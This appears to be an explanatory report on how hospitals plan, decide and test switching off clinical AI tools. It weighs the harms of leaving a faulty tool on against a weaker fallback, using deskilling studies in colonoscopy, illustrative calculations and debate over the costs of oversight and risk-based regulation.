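Some health systems now plan an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, attributes this to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders. But Joyce and colleagues found in March 2026 that hospitals had not widely adopted any procedures for keeping patients safe when using clinical AI. Their findings come from a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, so they are better evidence of what these people recommend than of how many hospitals follow the recommendations.

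Joyce and colleagues recommend that, before launch, the team deploying a tool write a plan for pausing or disabling it, including a substitute workflow so that care can continue. The plan should name the people who review monitoring results, manage updates and make the final decisions about safety. When one of them changes jobs, somebody else has to take over that role. A separate team should supervise the deployment and, if possible, share no members with the deploying team.

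Marcus Schabacker of ECRI has urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to act if it malfunctions. According to Health Data Management, this covers at least three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and returning it to service. The person who can act fastest may not be the best one to make all three. For example, the nurse in charge of a ward at night could suspend an alert there, while only people who have seen the evidence could decide to restore it.

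Authority to stop a system is of little use if it takes a long time to find the person who holds it. Three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals in the Michigan study each received an average of about 57 sepsis alerts a day. At that rate, every hour spent looking for someone with permission to stop the alerts would let through two or three more at each hospital. A committee that meets monthly can set the rules for stopping a system but meets too rarely to make the decision itself. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises hospitals to give oversight groups real authority and have them meet often enough to keep up with the technology. It also describes autonomy as "a dial, not a switch", which is consistent with first removing a tool's power to act while letting it continue to make suggestions.

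Limits agreed in advance can speed up the decision. Afdideh and colleagues tested their governance system, AEGIS, on public sepsis data. It rejected a model version if sensitivity fell below 65%, and flagged it for clinical review if sensitivity fell below 66% or specificity below 60%. Exceeding a separate limit on data drift triggered an alarm. However, the sensitivity limits for review and rejection are only one percentage point apart. The test set had 4,067 patients, and even if a tenth of them had sepsis, one point of sensitivity would be only about four patients. A hospital using limits like these would need a larger sample or a wider margin.

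Drills can show whether a plan works. During a quiet period, a hospital could ask the night staff to suspend a tool, time the process, and check that the tool's outputs have disappeared from every screen. Staff would then use the fallback for an hour. York recommends practising handovers both in simulation and on the ward, to find out whether staff can follow the procedure under real conditions. A drill may reveal that only one engineer has the password or that nobody on the ward remembers the paper checklist the AI replaced.

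A system needs a separate test before it returns to service. For a sepsis model, the hospital should first know what went wrong and run the repaired version in silent mode on patients admitted since the fault began, because earlier data may not contain the conditions that caused the fault. The hospital can then restore the alerts on one ward and set a date for checking the results before restoring them elsewhere. Michigan appears to have had its sepsis alerts running again by late 2021, when Karandeep Singh, who headed its Clinical Intelligence Committee, said the threshold of 6 was in use.

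## When does oversight make care less reliable?

Switching off an AI system helps patients only if the fallback is safer. Hospitals are seldom certain whether a system is failing, so they risk either leaving a faulty one on or replacing a working one with something worse.

### When to switch off

A hospital can decide by comparing the expected harm of each choice. If p is the probability that the AI is failing, the hospital should switch it off when

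p × (harm with failing AI) + (1 − p) × (harm with working AI) > harm under the fallback

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of every 1,000 patients, errors seriously harm 8 if the AI is failing, 2 if it is working and 4 under the fallback. If p is the probability that the AI is failing, the expected number of patients harmed with the AI on is 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p. This exceeds 4 when p is more than one third, so the hospital should sometimes switch off the AI even when it is probably still working.

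A single alarm may not raise p that far. Suppose 2% of models are failing, and the alarm goes off for 80% of failing models and 5% of working ones. Among 1,000 models, it goes off for 16 of the 20 failing models and 49 of the 980 working ones. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are correct, so p is about 25%. The hospital should leave the AI on while it checks, because the expected harm is about 3.5 per 1,000 patients, compared with 4 under the fallback.

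Suppose the second check is as accurate as the alarm and makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. If it also finds a fault, p rises to 84% and the hospital should switch off the AI. If it finds none, p falls to 6%. The table compares three policies, assuming that each of the 1,000 models serves 1,000 patients and that the second check takes very little time.

| Policy | Failing models switched off | Working models switched off | Patients harmed |
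|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all alarms | 0 | 0 | 2,120 |
| Switch off after one alarm | 16 | 49 | 2,154 |
| Switch off only if a second check agrees | about 13 | about 2 | about 2,070 |

Switching off a model whenever it triggers an alarm harms 34 more patients than having no alarm. Stopping 16 failing models spares 64 patients, but stopping 49 working ones harms 98.

The result depends on how common failures are. If 10% of models were failing, as might happen just after a software update, one alarm would raise p to 64%, and the hospital should switch the model off immediately.

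Suspending a working AI system can leave breast cancers undetected. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. If a similar programme suspended its AI while 10,000 women attended, it would find about 14 fewer cancers in that round. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

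The radiologists' workload would also rise immediately by about 80%. A department that had cut its staff after introducing the AI might be unable to cope.

### Colonoscopy without AI in four Polish clinics

The fallback may also get worse because doctors lose skill while using the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not choose when to use it. The researchers compared about three months before the clinics introduced the AI with about three months after.

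| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

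The study cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison clinics that never introduced AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel or why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy.

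The results with the AI on are another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI had raised adenoma detection by about 20% in relative terms. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with it than before they had it. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients may have changed. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

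If the clinics had compared only days with AI and days without it, they would have seen an apparent benefit of 3 points and missed that both rates were below the original rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the finding as a "signal", its label for results from a single study or a weak design. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

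### Later studies found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
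|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors showed a clear gain or loss once the AI was gone. But the study could have missed a moderate loss. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

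Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

Other studies are fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

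A hospital that suddenly suspends its AI is more like the Polish clinics than the Norwegian ones, because its doctors have no time to readjust. If they have lost skill, care without the AI will be worst on the first day and may improve over the following weeks.

In the invented example, suppose loss of skill raises harm under the fallback from 4 to 5 per 1,000 patients. The threshold for switching off the AI then rises from one third to one half. If investigators estimate p at 40%, the hospital should now leave the AI on, although it would have switched it off before the loss of skill. Expected harm is then 4.4 per 1,000 instead of 4, so patients are worse off even though the hospital has made the best available choice. If harm under the fallback reached 8 per 1,000, switching off would never help.

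Records from before the AI was introduced may therefore make the fallback of working without AI look safer than it is. From those records, the Polish clinics would have expected to find adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients without AI, but would have found them in only 224.

### What oversight costs

Joyce and colleagues describe the work involved but do not estimate its cost. They recommend that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, even if a vendor supplies it. Before launch, the owners' team assesses the risks, tests the tool on local patients where possible and writes a monitoring plan. After launch, staff investigate safety events, check how people use the tool, retrain users and review updates.

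Each review can involve many people. At Bryan Health, a US health system, five groups covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data have each written a 12-question assessment, so a full review has 60 questions. A separate group decides which tools need a full review. At Duke Health, when staff flag a safety report as involving AI, the tool's two owners investigate it with a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team.

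A hypothetical hospital with 40 models spends two hours a month checking each one, or 960 hours a year. It also spends 10 hours investigating each of 24 false alarms a year, the number expected from uncorrected monthly tests. The total is 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time job, excluding repairs of real faults. At $100 an hour, this costs $120,000 a year. Hospitals also pay for validation, maintenance, data storage and cybersecurity insurance.

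Audits cost small hospitals more per patient because they require about as many cases as audits at large hospitals. If staff review 400 sepsis cases at 15 minutes each, the audit takes 100 hours whether the hospital admits 5,000 or 50,000 patients a year, so the smaller hospital spends ten times as many staff hours per admission.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA in December 2025 that some rural and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, may lack the staff and money to oversee AI tools. It said this was why many of them had not adopted such tools. Joyce and colleagues warn of a growing "AI divide" between communities.

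Expensive oversight can therefore harm patients by keeping a useful tool out of their hospital. In the invented example, the harm rate is 4 per 1,000 without AI and 2.12 per 1,000 with an unmonitored AI that has a 2% chance of failing. But if 5% of working models began to fail each year and nobody noticed or repaired them, more than a third would be failing after eight years, and the average patient would be safer without AI. This is an argument for cheap, regular checks in small hospitals.

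### Should duties depend on risk?

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to match monitoring to a device's risk. Manufacturers might periodically repeat validation tests on lower-risk devices and continuously monitor higher-risk ones. The association argues that this would direct scarce staff and money to the tools that could do the most harm. It also wants manufacturers to take on most of the duties, because hospitals often cannot inspect a model's internals for flaws. Giving manufacturers these duties would save the association's members money, but the argument about access is sound.

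The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scheme that would rate devices on how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Oversight would be strictest for devices that rate high on both. Tools that patients use themselves might also need tighter controls, because patients are less likely to recognise an error.

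Industry supports the general idea. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two scales a "meaningful conceptual advance" but asks for refinements. The FDA received more than 500 responses, including this one, and their advice varies widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Healthcare groups also disagree about who should be responsible. Provider groups want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association instead assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

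The first argument for uniform duties is that a tool's risk is hard to know in advance. Companies may also describe their products in ways that avoid stricter rules, as they can under New York City's hiring law. Risk can change after launch, and a hospital that does not monitor a "low-risk" tool may never notice the change.

A failure that harms a small share of patients can still harm many people if the tool is widely used. Suppose a failing pump controller harms 1 in 100 patients. If a hospital uses it on 500 patients, it harms 5. A failing tool that ranks patients on waiting lists might harm only 1 in 5,000, but if a health service uses it for 100,000 people, it harms 20.

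Uniform duties would protect patients wherever they are treated. AMIA, a US association for specialists in health data, comes close to endorsing them in its *Washington Download* (2025). It supports continuous monitoring across different populations and settings, with measures of patient outcomes, safety, usability and equity as well as accuracy, but it does not call for identical duties for every tool.

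Setting the same minimum requirements for every tool, with extra duties for riskier ones, would answer much of the objection. The minimum could be a named owner, a record of versions, a way to report errors and a brief regular check. Joyce and colleagues suggest that user feedback and occasional reviews may be enough for lower-risk tools.

The American Hospital Association would go further and exempt decision-support tools that the law does not count as medical devices. It argues that hospitals sometimes build such tools for only about six months of use, so heavy requirements could delay them until they are no longer useful. But the law excludes these tools on the assumption that a clinician independently reviews each recommendation, and clinicians often accept wrong advice. Even a short-lived tool therefore needs a monitoring plan, though the plan can be short.

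### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage alarms | Fewer working systems switched off | A second check | A failing system stays on during the check |
| Practice without AI | A safer fallback | Staff time, or worse care on days without AI | Little evidence that it preserves skill |
| Shared monitoring | More reliable alarms | Data links and legal agreements | It can miss a fault at one hospital |
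| Stricter rules for grave errors | A faster response where delay is dangerous | More needless switch-offs | Someone has to judge the risk correctly |

A two-stage alarm works best if the second check uses different evidence from the first. For example, if a shift in the inputs triggers the first alarm, staff could review a sample of recent patients. The hospital should also set a deadline for the second check, so that a failing system does not stay on for weeks.

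Practice without AI may not prevent loss of skill. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of colonoscopies without it, yet detection fell. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that over-reliance can develop when operators don't have to stay actively engaged. That is a reason to also keep them involved while the AI is on.

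Practising without AI on real patients can also cause more harm than it prevents. In the invented example, treating 10% of patients without AI adds 0.2 harms per 1,000 patients overall. If the hospital suspends the AI 2% of the time, and practice reduces harm under the fallback from 5 to 4 per 1,000, the practice prevents only 0.02 harms per 1,000 patients overall. Practice may also help clinicians catch more errors while the AI is on, which this calculation leaves out. Using stored scans, recorded procedures and simulations avoids the added harm to patients, but nobody has shown how much skill they preserve.

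Shared monitoring can make a single alarm much more informative. If pooled data raised the alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 95% and cut its false positive rate from 5% to 1%, one alarm would raise p to 66% instead of 25%, which is high enough to switch the system off even with the weaker fallback. Pooling data would help small hospitals most. Joyce and colleagues cite the American College of Radiology's registry, which automatically combines results from participating organisations and reports back to each one. They also suggest that policymakers consider legally protecting hospitals that share safety information, because fear of lawsuits discourages hospitals from reporting problems openly.

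The switch-off rule also supports stricter treatment of tools that make serious errors. If a failing system harmed 40 patients per 1,000 instead of 8, the threshold would fall from one third to about 5%. A single alarm, with p at 25%, would then justify switching off the system before any second check. Errors that staff can reverse if they notice in time, such as placing a patient too low on a waiting list, call for less haste than irreversible ones, such as an insulin overdose.

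Stopping such a device can also be dangerous, so the decision still depends on the fallback. If harm under the fallback were 10 per 1,000, the threshold would be 21%, and one alarm would only just justify switching off. At 12 per 1,000 it would be 26%, and the hospital should confirm the fault first.
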